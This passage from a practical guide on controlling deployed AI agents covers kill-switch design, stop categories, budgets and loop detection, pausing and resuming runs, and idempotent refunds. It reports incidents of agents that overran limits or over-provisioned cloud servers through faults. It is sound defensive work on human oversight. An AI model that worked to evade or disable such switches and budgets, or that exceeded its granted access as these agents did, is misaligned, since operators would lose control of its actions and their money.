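| One tool (a capability toggle) | Refunds are going wrong, but replies are fine | About eight tickets an hour need an employee | Harm through the other tools |
| One run | The agent is stuck on one ticket | One unfinished ticket | The same fault in the next run |
| One customer | One account is sending forged claims | That customer's tickets wait | The same fraudster's other accounts |
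| One agent | The agent accepts forged receipts from anyone | About 42 tickets an hour need an employee | Other agents with the same fault |
| The fleet | Several agents share a stolen credential | All automated work stops | Copies of the credential outside the shop |

The supervisor could begin responding to the forged claims by turning off refunds. Stopping one customer would cover only one of the nine claims, since each came from a different account, and stopping the fleet would interrupt agents that don't handle refunds.

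Stopping the whole refund agent on a suspicion would still be cheap. If an employee takes six minutes to answer a ticket and costs $25 an hour, a one-hour stop that finds nothing wrong costs about $104 for the 42 tickets employees must answer. An hour of forged claims at one a minute costs $2,400, so stopping the agent is worthwhile even if the supervisor thinks there is only a 5% chance that the fraud is real. Turning off refunds alone would cost about $21 an hour, which is worthwhile at a 1% chance.

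These figures assume that employees are available to take over, and the calculation is very different for an agent that other systems depend on. Компьютерное Обозрение's *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (2026), a Ukrainian trade report, warns that shutting down an agent that runs payments or logistics could halt a whole company.

Such a company needs a fallback, like a simpler program or a manual procedure, and should practise using it. It may need the fallback even if it never presses its own switch. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because proposed U.S. laws would ensure that AI developers can suspend their models.

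### Reaching a safe state

Stopping everything at once can leave work in a dangerous state. The same problem arises with machines, and IEC 60204-1, an international standard for their electrical equipment, defines three categories of stop. The last column gives a rough equivalent for agents.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove the power immediately | End the processes and revoke the credentials at once |
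| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove the power | Finish a short list of cleanup steps, then end the processes and revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and keep the power on | Pause the run and leave its credentials valid |

Category 0 isn't always the safest choice. A crane that lifts scrap metal with an electromagnet, for example, drops its load when it loses power. Similarly, an agent may be moving 50 kettles from one warehouse to another in the stock database. If an immediate stop comes after it has subtracted them from the first warehouse but before it has added them to the second, the 50 kettles disappear from the website.

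For an ordinary malfunction, the shop should use a category 1 stop. The harness blocks new refunds, then sends a fixed message to any customer whose refund has gone through, assigns the ticket to an employee and releases anything the run had reserved. If this takes longer than 30 seconds, the harness ends the run anyway. If an attacker may control the agent, the shop should use a category 0 stop, because cleanup would give the attacker up to 30 more seconds.

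Ordinary code should do the cleanup rather than the model, because the model may be at fault. Once the harness has blocked the tools, it can safely prompt the model to write a note for the employee taking over, who should check the note against the log.

A category 2 stop is close to an interrupt and is useful when someone expects to resume the work soon. IEC 60204-1 requires emergency stops to be category 0 or 1, so category 2 doesn't qualify. The same rule makes sense for agents, since someone could resume a paused run by mistake.

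### Who or what may press it

Any employee on the customer-service shift should be able to stop the refund agent without asking permission, since a false alarm costs only about $104 an hour. Stopping the fleet costs more, so the shop might let only three or four people do it, with at least one always on call. The button should work from a phone and outside any chat with the agent, because Summer Yue lost time running to her computer. The agent's credentials must not let it change the switch.

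The people who run the agent may not control everything needed to stop it. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that the developer or owner of a technology doesn't necessarily have technical control of its shutdown mechanism. At the shop, engineers run the harness, but the finance team may control the Stripe account and a hosting company may control the network. The shop should arrange access to each of these before an incident, so that the supervisor doesn't have to look for phone numbers during one.

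Software could also trip the switch when there is a burst of refunds, a budget runs out, or a refund appears in Stripe's records but not in the gate's log. But a builder using daily averages can easily misjudge how often such a trigger will go off by mistake.

How often ordinary refunds would trigger the rule of stopping at the ninth refund in ten minutes depends on when they arrive. If the shop's 200 daily refunds arrived at random around the clock, they would trigger it about once in 15 months. If they all arrived during eight working hours, they would trigger it more than once a day. Raising the threshold to 14 would cut that to about once in six months, and forged claims arriving at one a minute on top of the usual refunds would still reach it in roughly ten minutes. The shop should therefore set the threshold from its refund counts for each hour of the day.

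An automatic trigger should also start with a narrow stop. It can turn off refunds and call the supervisor, who then decides whether to stop the agent. A false alarm then delays a few refunds while every other customer still gets a reply.

### When the switch itself is down

Many kill switches rely on a flag, a stored value that the agent's software reads before each action. The builder has to decide what happens if the software can't read the flag. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends failing closed, which means the agent stops, but its sample code treats a missing flag as permission to continue.

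Another problem with copying the sample is that it keeps the flag in an environment variable. A program receives this setting when it starts, and an operator normally can't change it from outside while the program is running. Hemingway notes that a production version would use a shared data store or a feature-flag service.

A version for the shop could work like this:

```
before each model request, tool call, child agent,
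queued item or scheduled job:
    read the stop flags for the fleet, the agent,
        the customer and the original run
    if the flags can't be read:
        use the last copy if it is under 60 seconds old
        otherwise pause this work and alert a person
    if any flag is set:
        stop this work and log it
```

The 60-second copy lets the agent keep working through a brief network fault. In a longer outage, the agent pauses within a minute. This has little effect on the shop, because a ten-minute outage delays about seven tickets. An attacker could also stop the agent by disabling the flag service, but that is better than letting an attacker disable the switch and keep the agent running.

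This check runs only between actions, so it can't interrupt a script that takes 20 minutes. The shop also needs a way to end processes directly. It should have a way to cut off the agent's access without the flag service, such as revoking the agent's key in Stripe's dashboard. Written instructions for doing this should be available even when the shop's own systems are down.

### Two commercial switches

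To use Okta's manual switch, an administrator separately disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues the agent's tokens. Okta tells customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure for the manual steps. It plans to add automatic triggers in a later release.

The switch doesn't end the agent's processes, and it can't revoke a credential that came from somewhere else, such as a Stripe key in a file. Disabling the authorization server could also cut off other applications that use it, so a customer should check for them.

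CrowdStrike, a security company whose Falcon sensor runs on its customers' computers, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. CrowdStrike (2026) says the switch uses the sensor to terminate malicious agents and prevent them from running again anywhere in the organisation. According to the press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), the switch can also cut off the agent's access to the company network. An authorised administrator has to trigger it, and the system records every action.

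The version available at launch seems to have done less. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the switch blocked an agent's access to AI models through a connected gateway. It also reports that CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the computer itself but had given no date. The summary of CrowdStrike's announcement similarly describes control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. The release page warns that it may describe unreleased features.

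| Product | What it cuts off | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | New access tokens | Running processes, tokens not yet expired or revoked, and credentials from elsewhere |
| CrowdStrike, as reported at launch | Model access through a connected gateway | Running scripts, queued work, credentials, and models the agent reaches by another route |
| CrowdStrike, as advertised | The agent's process, its restarts and its network access | Work that other companies have accepted, and agents on machines without the sensor |

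Until a demonstration shows CrowdStrike's switch ending a process, a buyer should assume that it only blocks model access. In the kettle incident, even a switch that worked as advertised might not stop the seven queued emails or the refund retry, because the shop's own programs send those. A company that used both products would still have to build step 4 itself.

### Before restarting

Restarting should take more authority than stopping, because a wrong restart brings the harm back. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike's switch requires a person to decide both to cut an agent off and to reinstate its access. Under the machine-safety standard, resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine, only allow it to be started. Clearing the shop's stop flag should likewise leave the queues on hold until someone releases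 them.

Before anyone restarts the refund agent, the shop should:

- identify the cause, and show that the fix rejects the forged claims that got through;
- compare Stripe's records with the log to find every refund the agent made during the incident;
- replace any credential that an attacker could have copied;
- go through the held emails, retries and scheduled jobs, and cancel any that came from the faulty runs;
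- cancel pending approvals and unused ones, since they rest on facts gathered before the stop.

The shop can then restore the agent in stages. It might start with order lookups and emails, then turn refunds on and have a supervisor review every refund in the first 50 tickets. That would be about ten refunds, or 20 minutes of work at two minutes each.

The shop should also release the ticket backlog gradually. After a three-hour stop, about 125 tickets are waiting, and roughly 25 of them will lead to a refund. If the harness processes all the tickets at once, 25 refunds within a few minutes will set off the automatic trigger and stop the agent again. The shop should still leave the trigger on, because the fix may not have worked.

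## Setting budgets that stop a runaway loop

A budget can stop an agent that is wasting money on its own computing, which wouldn't set off an automatic trigger that monitors refunds. The budget needs only a count and a limit.

The case of the accounting agent that ran up a $50,000 bill comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that a global financial-services company used the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, with direct read and write access to its billing databases. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. Without being attacked, the agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour and disrupting live transactions. *One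 runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same cost.

That is about $14 a second, or $3.33 a call. At that average rate, a $500 cap would have tripped after about 36 seconds and 150 calls. An agent that waits for each response before choosing its next step rarely makes four calls a second, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel.

The cap would have limited the bill, but it might not have prevented the disrupted transactions, because 150 calls can damage a lot of records. The company also needed a limit on writes or, as Churchill suggests, an agent that could only propose corrections for someone else to apply.

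### How loops start

Many loops start with an error message that doesn't explain what went wrong. If the shop's order lookup returns "Error: request failed", it could mean that the database was briefly busy or that the order doesn't exist. Retrying makes sense only in the first case. A better message would be "No order 5512 exists. Ask the customer to check the number."

A tool can also cause a loop without reporting an error. To test its cost controls, Microsoft gave a research agent real search results with some of the text cut off and the prices masked. The agent kept searching because it never got the information it needed.

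Retries can multiply when more than one layer retries. Suppose the database library tries each request three times, the lookup tool tries the library three times, and the harness tries the tool three times. One tool call can then produce 27 requests, and five such calls from the model can produce 135. Only one of these layers should retry, with a longer wait each time. The shop should also count attempts per ticket, because a harness that restarts a failed ticket starts a new run with a fresh budget.

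If every agent can start three others, one ticket can produce 39 child agents after three levels. They should all draw on the original run's budget, since otherwise an agent could get more money by starting another.

Some agents loop because nobody told them what counts as done. The instruction "issue or refuse the refund, then email the customer" has a clear end, unlike "make sure the customer is happy", and the harness can check that both steps happened.

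A loop can also span several short runs. For example, an agent might email a customer who is on holiday, the customer's automatic reply opens a new ticket, and the agent answers that too. Each run costs a few cents and finishes normally, so a per-run limit wouldn't stop the loop. A limit of five emails per customer per day would.

### Why the cost accelerates

A long run costs much more than its number of turns suggests, because the harness sends the model the whole conversation again on every turn. If the conversation starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens per turn, n turns read this many tokens in total:

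nc + gn(n − 1)/2

With c = 10,000 and g = 2,000, the four-turn kettle run reads 52,000 tokens. A 50-turn run reads 2.95 million and a 500-turn run reads 254.5 million, so ten times as many turns use 86 times as many tokens.

The table shows the cost at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens read. It leaves out the tokens the model writes, which usually cost more each but are far fewer in a loop like this.

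| | 4 turns | 50 turns | 500 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price for everything | $0.05 | $2.95 | $254.50 |
| With caching | $0.02 | $0.39 | $26.36 |
| With compaction | $0.05 | $2.72 | $30.86 |

With caching, the provider stores its processing of the unchanged start of the conversation and charges less to reuse it, here a tenth of the normal price. This cuts the cost of a long loop by about 90%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns, so 500 turns cost 67 times as much as 50. The stored copy also expires, so the provider may charge full price again after a long wait between turns.

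The compaction row assumes that the harness summarises the conversation down to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000. The cost then grows roughly in line with the number of turns. But compaction also lets the loop run indefinitely, whereas without it a model that accepts 200,000 tokens would run out of room after about 95 turns. If the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may also repeat it.

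These figures are for one agent. Microsoft estimates the number of model calls in a run by multiplying the number of sequential steps by the number of parallel agents. Ten child agents that each looped for 500 turns would cost $2,545 without caching or compaction.

### What to limit

Each kind of limit misses something that another would catch.

| Limit on | What it catches well | What it misses |
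|---|---|---|
| Steps | Any long loop in one agent | A few very expensive steps; child agents with their own counts |
| Tokens | Conversations that keep growing | Paid tools, rented servers and harmful actions |
| Money | Any cost the harness can price | Charges that arrive later; harmful actions that cost almost nothing |
| Time | Runs that hang | Fast spending, such as $50,000 in under an hour |
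| Spending rate | Sudden bursts | A slow loop that runs for weeks |
| Side effects | Repeated refunds, emails or deletions | Loops that only read and think |
| Repeated calls | Simple loops, often within a few turns | Loops in which each call is slightly different |

A token limit would have done little to reduce the $6,531 AWS bill that an agent ran up in May 2026. Lan Tian (2026) documented the case in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, and InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) summarises it. The operator had given the agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline to scan DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus other equipment, and then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating everything. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged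 the card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

Most of that money went on servers, which an agent can order with a few cheap model calls. The charges would also have continued after the run ended, because a rented server costs money until someone shuts it down. The operator needed a limit on the number and size of servers. AWS customers can set one outside the agent, with an account policy that blocks expensive server types.

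Limits on side effects should often count something other than calls. One call can email 40,000 customers, so the shop should count recipients as well as emails. Its refund budget is separate from the running total used to decide when a refund goes to a supervisor, because the budget must also work when no supervisor is available.

A time limit shouldn't include time spent waiting for approval. Otherwise, a run could reach its limit because the supervisor was at lunch.

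### Detecting repeated calls

A budget lets a loop continue until it has used up its allowance, but software can often spot one earlier by looking for repetition:

```
after each tool call:
    f = hash(tool + arguments + result)
    n = how often f occurs in the last 12 calls
    if n = 3: tell the model that repeating this call isn't working
    if n = 5: end the run and alert a person
```

Checking the last 12 calls, rather than only consecutive ones, also catches an agent that alternates between two useless actions. The hash includes the result because repeating a call can be useful if the result has changed. The harness has to remove timestamps and request numbers from the result before hashing it, or results that are otherwise identical won't match.

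The detector also flags some legitimate behaviour. If the agent checks every minute whether a courier has collected a parcel, it may get "not yet" 20 times. The shop could give the agent a tool that waits for the collection and returns once, which also saves 19 turns.

A model that rewords its search each time will get past this detector. To catch this loop, the harness has to measure progress towards the goal. For a coding agent, the measure might be the lowest number of failing tests so far. The current number wouldn't work as well, because an agent that fixes one test by breaking another keeps changing it without making progress. The refund agent's progress is harder to measure, since a ticket can go from "open" to "resolved" in one step after several useful lookups. The shop would do better to rely on a turn limit for that agent.

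### Counting after a call or reserving before it

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to add up the cost after each call:

```
before a call:
    refuse it if spent >= cap
after the call:
    spent = spent + actual cost
```

With this method, an agent that makes one call at a time can exceed the cap by at most the cost of one call. Anthropic's toolkit works roughly this way. The refund agent's calls cost a cent or two, so the excess hardly matters.

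Parallel calls make overspending much worse. Suppose a run has a $50 cap, has spent $49.99, and starts 40 calls that cost $2 each. The harness allows all 40 because none of their costs have been added to the total yet, and the run ends up spending almost $130. In general, the excess can be as large as the number of parallel calls times the maximum cost of one call.

The harness can prevent this by setting aside the maximum cost of each call before making it:

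```
before a call:
    most = the most this call could cost
    in one step:
        if spent + most > cap: refuse the call
        if spent + reserved + most > cap: wait, then check again
        otherwise: reserved = reserved + most
after the call, in one step:
    reserved = reserved - most
    spent = spent + actual cost
if the outcome is unknown:
    keep the reservation until someone checks with the provider
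```

If each call must reserve its $2 maximum from a $50 budget before it runs, at most 25 calls can run at once, and the total can't pass $50. The budget check and the reservation have to happen in one step, because otherwise two calls could both reserve the last $2.

The main drawback is that some of the budget goes unused. If a call can cost up to $2 but usually costs 20 cents, the harness starts refusing calls once a run with a $50 budget has spent more than $48, even though the remaining money would probably cover several more. A tighter limit on the model's output length leaves less of the budget unused by lowering the maximum cost of a call.

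A reservation is reliable only if the call can't cost more than the amount reserved. For a model call, the harness can calculate the maximum cost from the length of the conversation, the output limit and current prices. But if a client library retries a failed request without reporting the retries to the harness, one reservation may have to cover three charges. The provider may also charge extra for web searches it runs. A call that rents a server has no maximum cost unless something will shut the server down, so the harness should schedule the shutdown and reserve the cost of running the server until then.

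All parts of a run must also use the same count. Microsoft got this wrong in an early version of TokenOps, its open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs. A research agent and a summarising agent shared a run with a $2 cap, but they ran as separate processes, each with its own counter. Together they could spend $4, even though the system passed every test. Microsoft fixed this by moving the count to a shared ledger.

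By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the shared ledger before each call and updates the shared ledger afterwards. This avoids a network request before the call, but the local copy can be out of date. Operators can instead set TokenOps to read the shared ledger before every call. The extra delay should be small compared with the seconds that a model call often takes, so the stricter setting seems worth using for any run that makes expensive calls in parallel.

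### Alerts, automatic refills and hard limits

Cloud and model providers offer their own spending controls, and some of them don't stop anything.

| Setting | What happens at the limit | How far a loop can go past it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Someone gets a message | As far as it likes until someone acts |
| Automatic refill | The provider charges the card again | Until the card fails or the refills reach a ceiling |
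| Cap based on billing data | The provider blocks further use once its figures catch up | By everything spent during the delay |
| Prepaid credit without refills | The provider refuses new requests | By the requests in progress, and by more if the balance updates slowly |
| Reservation in the harness | The harness refuses the call | Not at all, if the maximum is right |

InfoQ reports that AWS billing data can be up to 24 hours old, and that AWS Budgets, the company's tool for spending limits, relies on this data even when a customer has set it to act automatically. At the accounting agent's rate, an agent would spend $1.2 million in that time. Google Cloud's spend cap also takes effect late.

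A three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 in a single day because of theft rather than a runaway loop. According to InfoQ, attackers took access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The agency had planned to use only Haiku, a cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100, but the keys worked for every model on the service. A budget in the agency's own harness wouldn't have helped, because the attackers didn't use the harness. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have reduced the loss.

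InfoQ recommends alerts based on activity as well as cost. AWS records a new server or a model call within minutes, while the charge may not appear until the next day. The accounting agent spent about $833 a minute, so even a five-minute delay would have cost over $4,000.

Prepaid credit is a simple way to set a harder limit, as long as automatic refills are off. If each refill added $100 when the balance ran low, the accounting agent would have triggered a refill about every seven seconds. A shop that needs refills to avoid running out of credit over the weekend should set a monthly ceiling on them.

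Most provider limits, like Google Cloud's cap, cover a whole account, project or key instead of one run. Microsoft sees the same weakness in gateways between agents and models, although these can refuse a request before it costs anything. Its comparison lists LiteLLM, Portkey and Cloudflare's AI Gateway as counting by units such as user, team or key, and TokenOps as counting by run. But Microsoft is comparing its own system with other products, and its reference list describes LiteLLM's documentation as covering budgets for agent sessions, so a buyer should check what each product does now.

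The shop should use both kinds of limit. The harness can stop work on one bad ticket, and the provider's limit still applies if the harness has a bug or someone steals the key. The refund agent needs its own key with the provider, as it does with Stripe, so that reaching the provider's limit doesn't stop the shop's other work.

### TokenOps: changing the next call before ending the run

When a run nears its budget, TokenOps first tries to make it cheaper. In Microsoft's test with the garbled search results, it did the following:

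1. At about 80% of the budget, it switched the run to a cheaper model and told the agent to answer from the information it already had.
2. When the next call could have cost more than the money left, it limited how much the model could write.
3. When spending reached the cap, it halted the run and recorded which rule had ended it.

After a halt, TokenOps refuses every further call in that run until an operator resumes it. Its ten rules also cover the number of steps, repeated actions, parallel calls and very large tool results. TokenOps stores those results separately so that the model doesn't have to read them in full. The rules are ordinary software, so the model does not control whether its run continues.

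Microsoft tested TokenOps in 27 trials and compared it with having no cost controls:

| | No controls | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $0.068 | $0.014 |
| Runs that finished within the cap | 18 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

The 79% saving comes from a small test by the system's developer, with runs that cost only a few cents. The result in the second row is partly due to the design, since a system built to keep runs under a cap should have more of them finish under it. Microsoft also says that TokenOps doesn't judge whether an answer is correct, so the cheaper runs may have given worse answers. The figures also don't show whether a plain limit on turns would have saved as much.

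Microsoft prefers to try steering an agent before halting it, because halting a legitimate run causes its own outage. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* similarly recommends slowing agents down in stages instead of shutting them off completely. Churchill wants an agent to stop and call a person when it reaches its ceiling or an error it can't resolve.

Churchill's approach is safer for an agent like the accounting agent. Even slowed to a tenth of its speed, that agent would still have cost $5,000 an hour and could have written to the billing databases. Steering suits work where a partial answer is useful, such as a research summary with missing prices marked.

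Telling an agent to "answer from what you have" could be dangerous when it is deciding on a refund, because it might approve a claim without finishing its checks. When a ticket nears its budget limit, the shop's harness should remove the refund tool and ask the model for a short note to the employee who will take over. The harness also has to reserve enough money for that note.

### Choosing a cap from past runs

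A cap should be high enough for nearly all successful runs to finish. To set one, the shop can check how many turns successful runs took over a few weeks and what they cost. It should leave out runs that looped, or they will make the cap too high. If some types of ticket normally take much longer than others, the shop should look at each type separately.

Suppose the shop has two weeks of data covering about 14,000 runs, almost all successful. Of the successful runs, 99% took nine turns or fewer, 99.9% took 15 or fewer, and the longest took 19.

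| Turn limit | Good runs stopped per day | Employee time to finish them | Most a looping run can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | $25 | $0.16 |
| 15 | 1 | $2.50 | $0.36 |
| 20 | 0 | $0 | $0.58 |

The last column uses the full price without caching, and the employee figures assume six minutes per ticket at $25 an hour. Lowering the limit from 20 to 15 saves 22 cents on each looping run but costs $2.50 a day in employee time, so it saves money only if at least 12 runs loop each day. The shop should choose 20. The answer would be different for the accounting agent, whose calls averaged $3.33, because five extra turns of one call each would cost almost $17.

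The shop's separate $1 cap is for runs with unusually large turns. If an order lookup returns the whole order history by mistake, a run could cost more in three turns than a normal loop does in 20.

Statistical rules can set the threshold badly. AWS describes mature monitoring as using thresholds of two and three standard deviations, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. If costs followed a bell curve, about one run in 1,000 would be more than three standard deviations above the average. But agent costs tend to include a few very large values. In the exponential distribution, a common one with that shape, about 18 runs in 1,000 would exceed the same threshold. For the shop, that would mean 18 false alarms a day. Setting the threshold by counting past runs directly avoids this problem.

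Limits on single runs don't protect the shop from a fault that affects every run. The agent normally costs about $60 a day, or $2.50 an hour. If a bad software update made every run loop to 20 turns, the cost would rise to about $24 an hour, and a limit of $10 an hour would trip after about 25 minutes. Stopping the whole agent at that point would disrupt little work, because it isn't finishing any tickets. The shop should still check the limit against its busiest hours, as it does for the refund trigger.

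A cap can make the data misleading. With a 20-turn limit, the records will never contain a successful run of 25 turns, even if harder tickets now need that many. The shop could let one randomly chosen ticket in every 100 run for up to 40 turns, with a $2 cap. Even if all ten of the day's chosen tickets looped, they would cost less than $20. If several of the chosen tickets succeed after turn 20, the normal limit is too low. The shop should repeat this check whenever it changes the model, the tools or the instructions, since any of these changes can affect how many turns a ticket takes.

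## Interrupting a run, then resuming or ending it

When a ticket reaches the shop's 20-turn limit, the harness can pause the run instead of ending it and let someone decide what happens next. Pausing is fairly easy, but resuming is harder because the harness has to work out which side effects have already happened and whether earlier approvals still make sense.

### Who or what interrupts a run

| Source | Example | What the run needs before it continues |
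|---|---|---|
| A person | An operator pauses the agent because the order database is down | That operator's decision, or a colleague's |
| The agent | It asks a question or requests a refund that needs approval | An answer to that particular call |
| A limit | The run reaches 20 turns | A higher limit or a different plan |

The saved record should include who or what stopped the run, because the status a platform reports may not. Anthropic's *Session event stream* describes separate codes for hosted agents that stop because a call needs an answer or because they reach a spending cap. But an agent that a person interrupted reports "end_turn", the same code as one that finished normally. If the shop's software closed every ticket with that code, it would also close the tickets an operator had paused.

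An interrupt can take effect between steps or during one. Cutting off a model's response wastes some tokens but changes nothing outside the run. Cutting off a refund call is riskier, because the harness may stop waiting just after Stripe has accepted the request. Anthropic stops a model response immediately, but an interrupt can take longer while tools are running. According to Docker's *Budget*, Docker's agent software checks its limits only between turns, so a ten-minute limit won't stop a tool that is already running.

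The harness should let most calls with side effects finish before pausing. A script halfway through emailing 40,000 customers is an exception, and someone should end its process at once. The harness then has to record the outcome as unknown. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) demonstrated that a framework may report that it has cancelled a tool while the tool keeps running in another thread.

### What to save

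| Save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the original instructions | The agent repeats a failed approach or forgets a restriction |
| Pending calls, with all their arguments | The model has to write the call again and may change the amount |
| Side effects so far, each marked done, failed or unknown, with its idempotency key | The run repeats a refund |
| The budget used, including turns and refunds | The run gets a fresh allowance |
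| The versions of the model, instructions, tools and policy | New software misreads the old state, or old rules stay in force |

Docker keeps its budget counters in memory, so they reset to zero when the server restarts, even if the software restores the conversation and its past costs. A run with a $1 cap could spend $10 if the server restarted nine times.

OpenAI advises storing a version marker with a run that may wait a long time, so that the application can load it with matching code. However, if the shop lowers its refund limit while a run is paused, the run should follow the new limit when it resumes. The old policy version number is still useful for explaining earlier decisions, and if it differs from the current one, the harness should check every pending call again.

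Saved state shouldn't include access tokens. The harness can get new ones when the run resumes, so the run can't regain access that someone revoked while it was paused.

### Resuming without repeating a step

Suppose one step in the shop's workflow emails a customer that a supervisor is reviewing the claim, then pauses for the supervisor's decision. In LangGraph, the customer gets the email twice because, as LangChain's *Interrupts* explains, a resumed run reruns the node (the step containing the interrupt) from the beginning.

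Khan confirmed this in the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The OpenAI Agents SDK, Microsoft Agent Framework and LlamaIndex Workflows kept completed work instead. Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, did too. It records the result of each completed action and reuses it when it replays the workflow.

LangChain recommends putting side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node. It also warns against skipping an interrupt when a node runs again, because LangGraph matches answers to the interrupts within a node by their order. Suppose a node requests approval for a $60 refund and then an $800 one, and the supervisor approves the first. If the $60 refund is no longer needed when the node restarts, and the code skips that request, LangGraph applies the supervisor's approval to the $800 refund. Giving each refund its own node avoids this.

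Saving completed results doesn't remove the risk entirely. The harness could crash after Stripe issues a refund but before the harness saves the result. When it restarts, its records look the same as if Stripe had never received the request.

### How an idempotency key prevents a second refund

An idempotency key closes this gap, as long as the harness saves the key before it sends the request:

1. The harness creates a key for a $38 kettle refund, saves it with the call, and sends both to Stripe.
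2. Stripe issues the refund, but the harness crashes before the response arrives.
3. The harness restarts, finds a call with no result, and sends it again with the same key.
4. Stripe recognises the key and returns the original result. The customer has received $38.

If step 3 used a new key, Stripe would treat the request as a separate refund. If the customer had ordered only the kettle, Stripe would refuse the second refund because refunds can't exceed the original charge, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. If the order were larger, the customer would receive $76 in total.

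Checking whether the refund exists before retrying can still lead to a duplicate. Li (2026) proves this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* by comparing a request that never reached the service with one that is still on its way. The check finds no refund in either case, so software that eventually resends the request in the first case will also resend it in the second, where the original can still arrive. Waiting before the check helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay. Reusing the key works in both cases because the service carries out only one of the two requests.

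The harness should create the key, not the model. In a small pilot, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found that a model tended to generate a new identifier when it rewrote a failed operation. Calculating the key from the call's contents can make separate actions look like repeats. If two $60 toasters on one order arrive broken in separate weeks, the two refund calls may be identical and so produce the same key. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

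Keys also expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* says that Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours, and advises against retrying after that, even with the old key. If a run pauses at 5 pm on Friday with a refund's outcome unknown, resending the refund on Monday morning could refund the customer twice. The harness should instead look up the refund in Stripe's records and, if they don't show whether it went through, leave it for an employee to resolve.

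### When an old approval no longer fits

When a run resumes, the harness has to recheck the facts behind an approval, even if it uses idempotency keys. A key prevents the agent from issuing the same refund twice, but the agent could still issue a refund that the shop no longer owes.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) tested how much it helps to check an approval again just before acting. It replayed 43 proposed actions, 23 of which should not have gone ahead given how circumstances turned out. When the software checked each approval only once, 15 of those 23 took effect. When it tied each approval to the current facts, only one did. In that case, the facts changed after the software had sent the action but before the action was complete.

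The second check raised the number of actions people had to review from five to 14. These were scripted cases, so the shop's own figures could be very different. But checking an $800 refund again costs much less than getting it wrong.

A time limit on approvals is a cruder protection, because some situations change faster than others. *Approved Too Late* (2026) found that between 5% and 48% of decisions in five simulated environments would have changed after the same delay. The shop could reasonably let an approval to correct a spelling mistake last a week, but an approval to ship the last television in stock might be wrong within minutes.

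### After a limit trips

An operator who finds a run paused at its limit has four options, and each requires different evidence.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Evidence the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the limit | The run is making progress and has little left to do | New results since the last few turns, the remaining steps and their likely cost |
| Redirect the run | The goal is right but the method isn't working | The call that keeps failing, and another way to get the information |
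| Hand it to a person | The task needs judgement or access the agent lacks | Completed effects, unknown outcomes and what the customer has been told |
| End it | The task is unsafe, unnecessary or too expensive | Any half-finished work, and who will deal with it |

A message saying only "budget reached" doesn't help anyone decide whether to resume the run or end it. Microsoft's TokenOps logs the rule that ended the run, the step where it ended, and the calls that led there. If the log shows that the agent ran the same search ten times, a larger budget will probably lead to more of the same searches.

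Extending a limit should require approval like any other risky action. The request should state the new limit, what the run has spent and what it has achieved. As with other approvals, the agent should not decide, and usually neither should the person who assigned the task. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for shared chat channels, the person who made the request has to ask an administrator to raise the spending limit. Docker requires a change to the configuration file instead of offering a "continue" button, which people might soon click without reading.

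In Anthropic's hosted agents, paused work resumes automatically as soon as someone raises or removes the session's budget, according to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, so the operator should fix the problem and cancel outdated requests first. Raising the budget is safer than removing it, because a session can't get a budget back once it's removed.

Extending the turn limit rarely makes sense for an ordinary ticket at the shop. Going from 20 turns to 30 costs up to 59 cents in model use, plus 83 cents for two minutes of a supervisor's time. If an employee can finish the ticket for $2.50, extensions have to succeed at least 57% of the time to save money. The longest successful run in the shop's records took 19 turns, so runs that reach 20 are unlikely to succeed that often.

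### Undoing half-finished work

Ending a run can leave a task partly done. Sometimes the best response is to finish it, for example by sending the email that should have followed a refund. Otherwise the shop may need a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one.

Suppose an agent arranging an exchange reserves a replacement kettle, books a courier and refunds a $10 price difference, and then the customer cancels. The harness should usually undo the newest effects first, because later effects can depend on earlier ones. If it released the kettle before cancelling the courier, another customer could buy the kettle and the courier would have nothing to collect.

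| Effect | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| $10 refund | Ask the customer to repay it, or deduct it from a later refund | The shop may never get the money back |
| Courier booking | Cancel it | A $5 fee |
| Reserved kettle | Release it | Possibly a lost sale while it was reserved |

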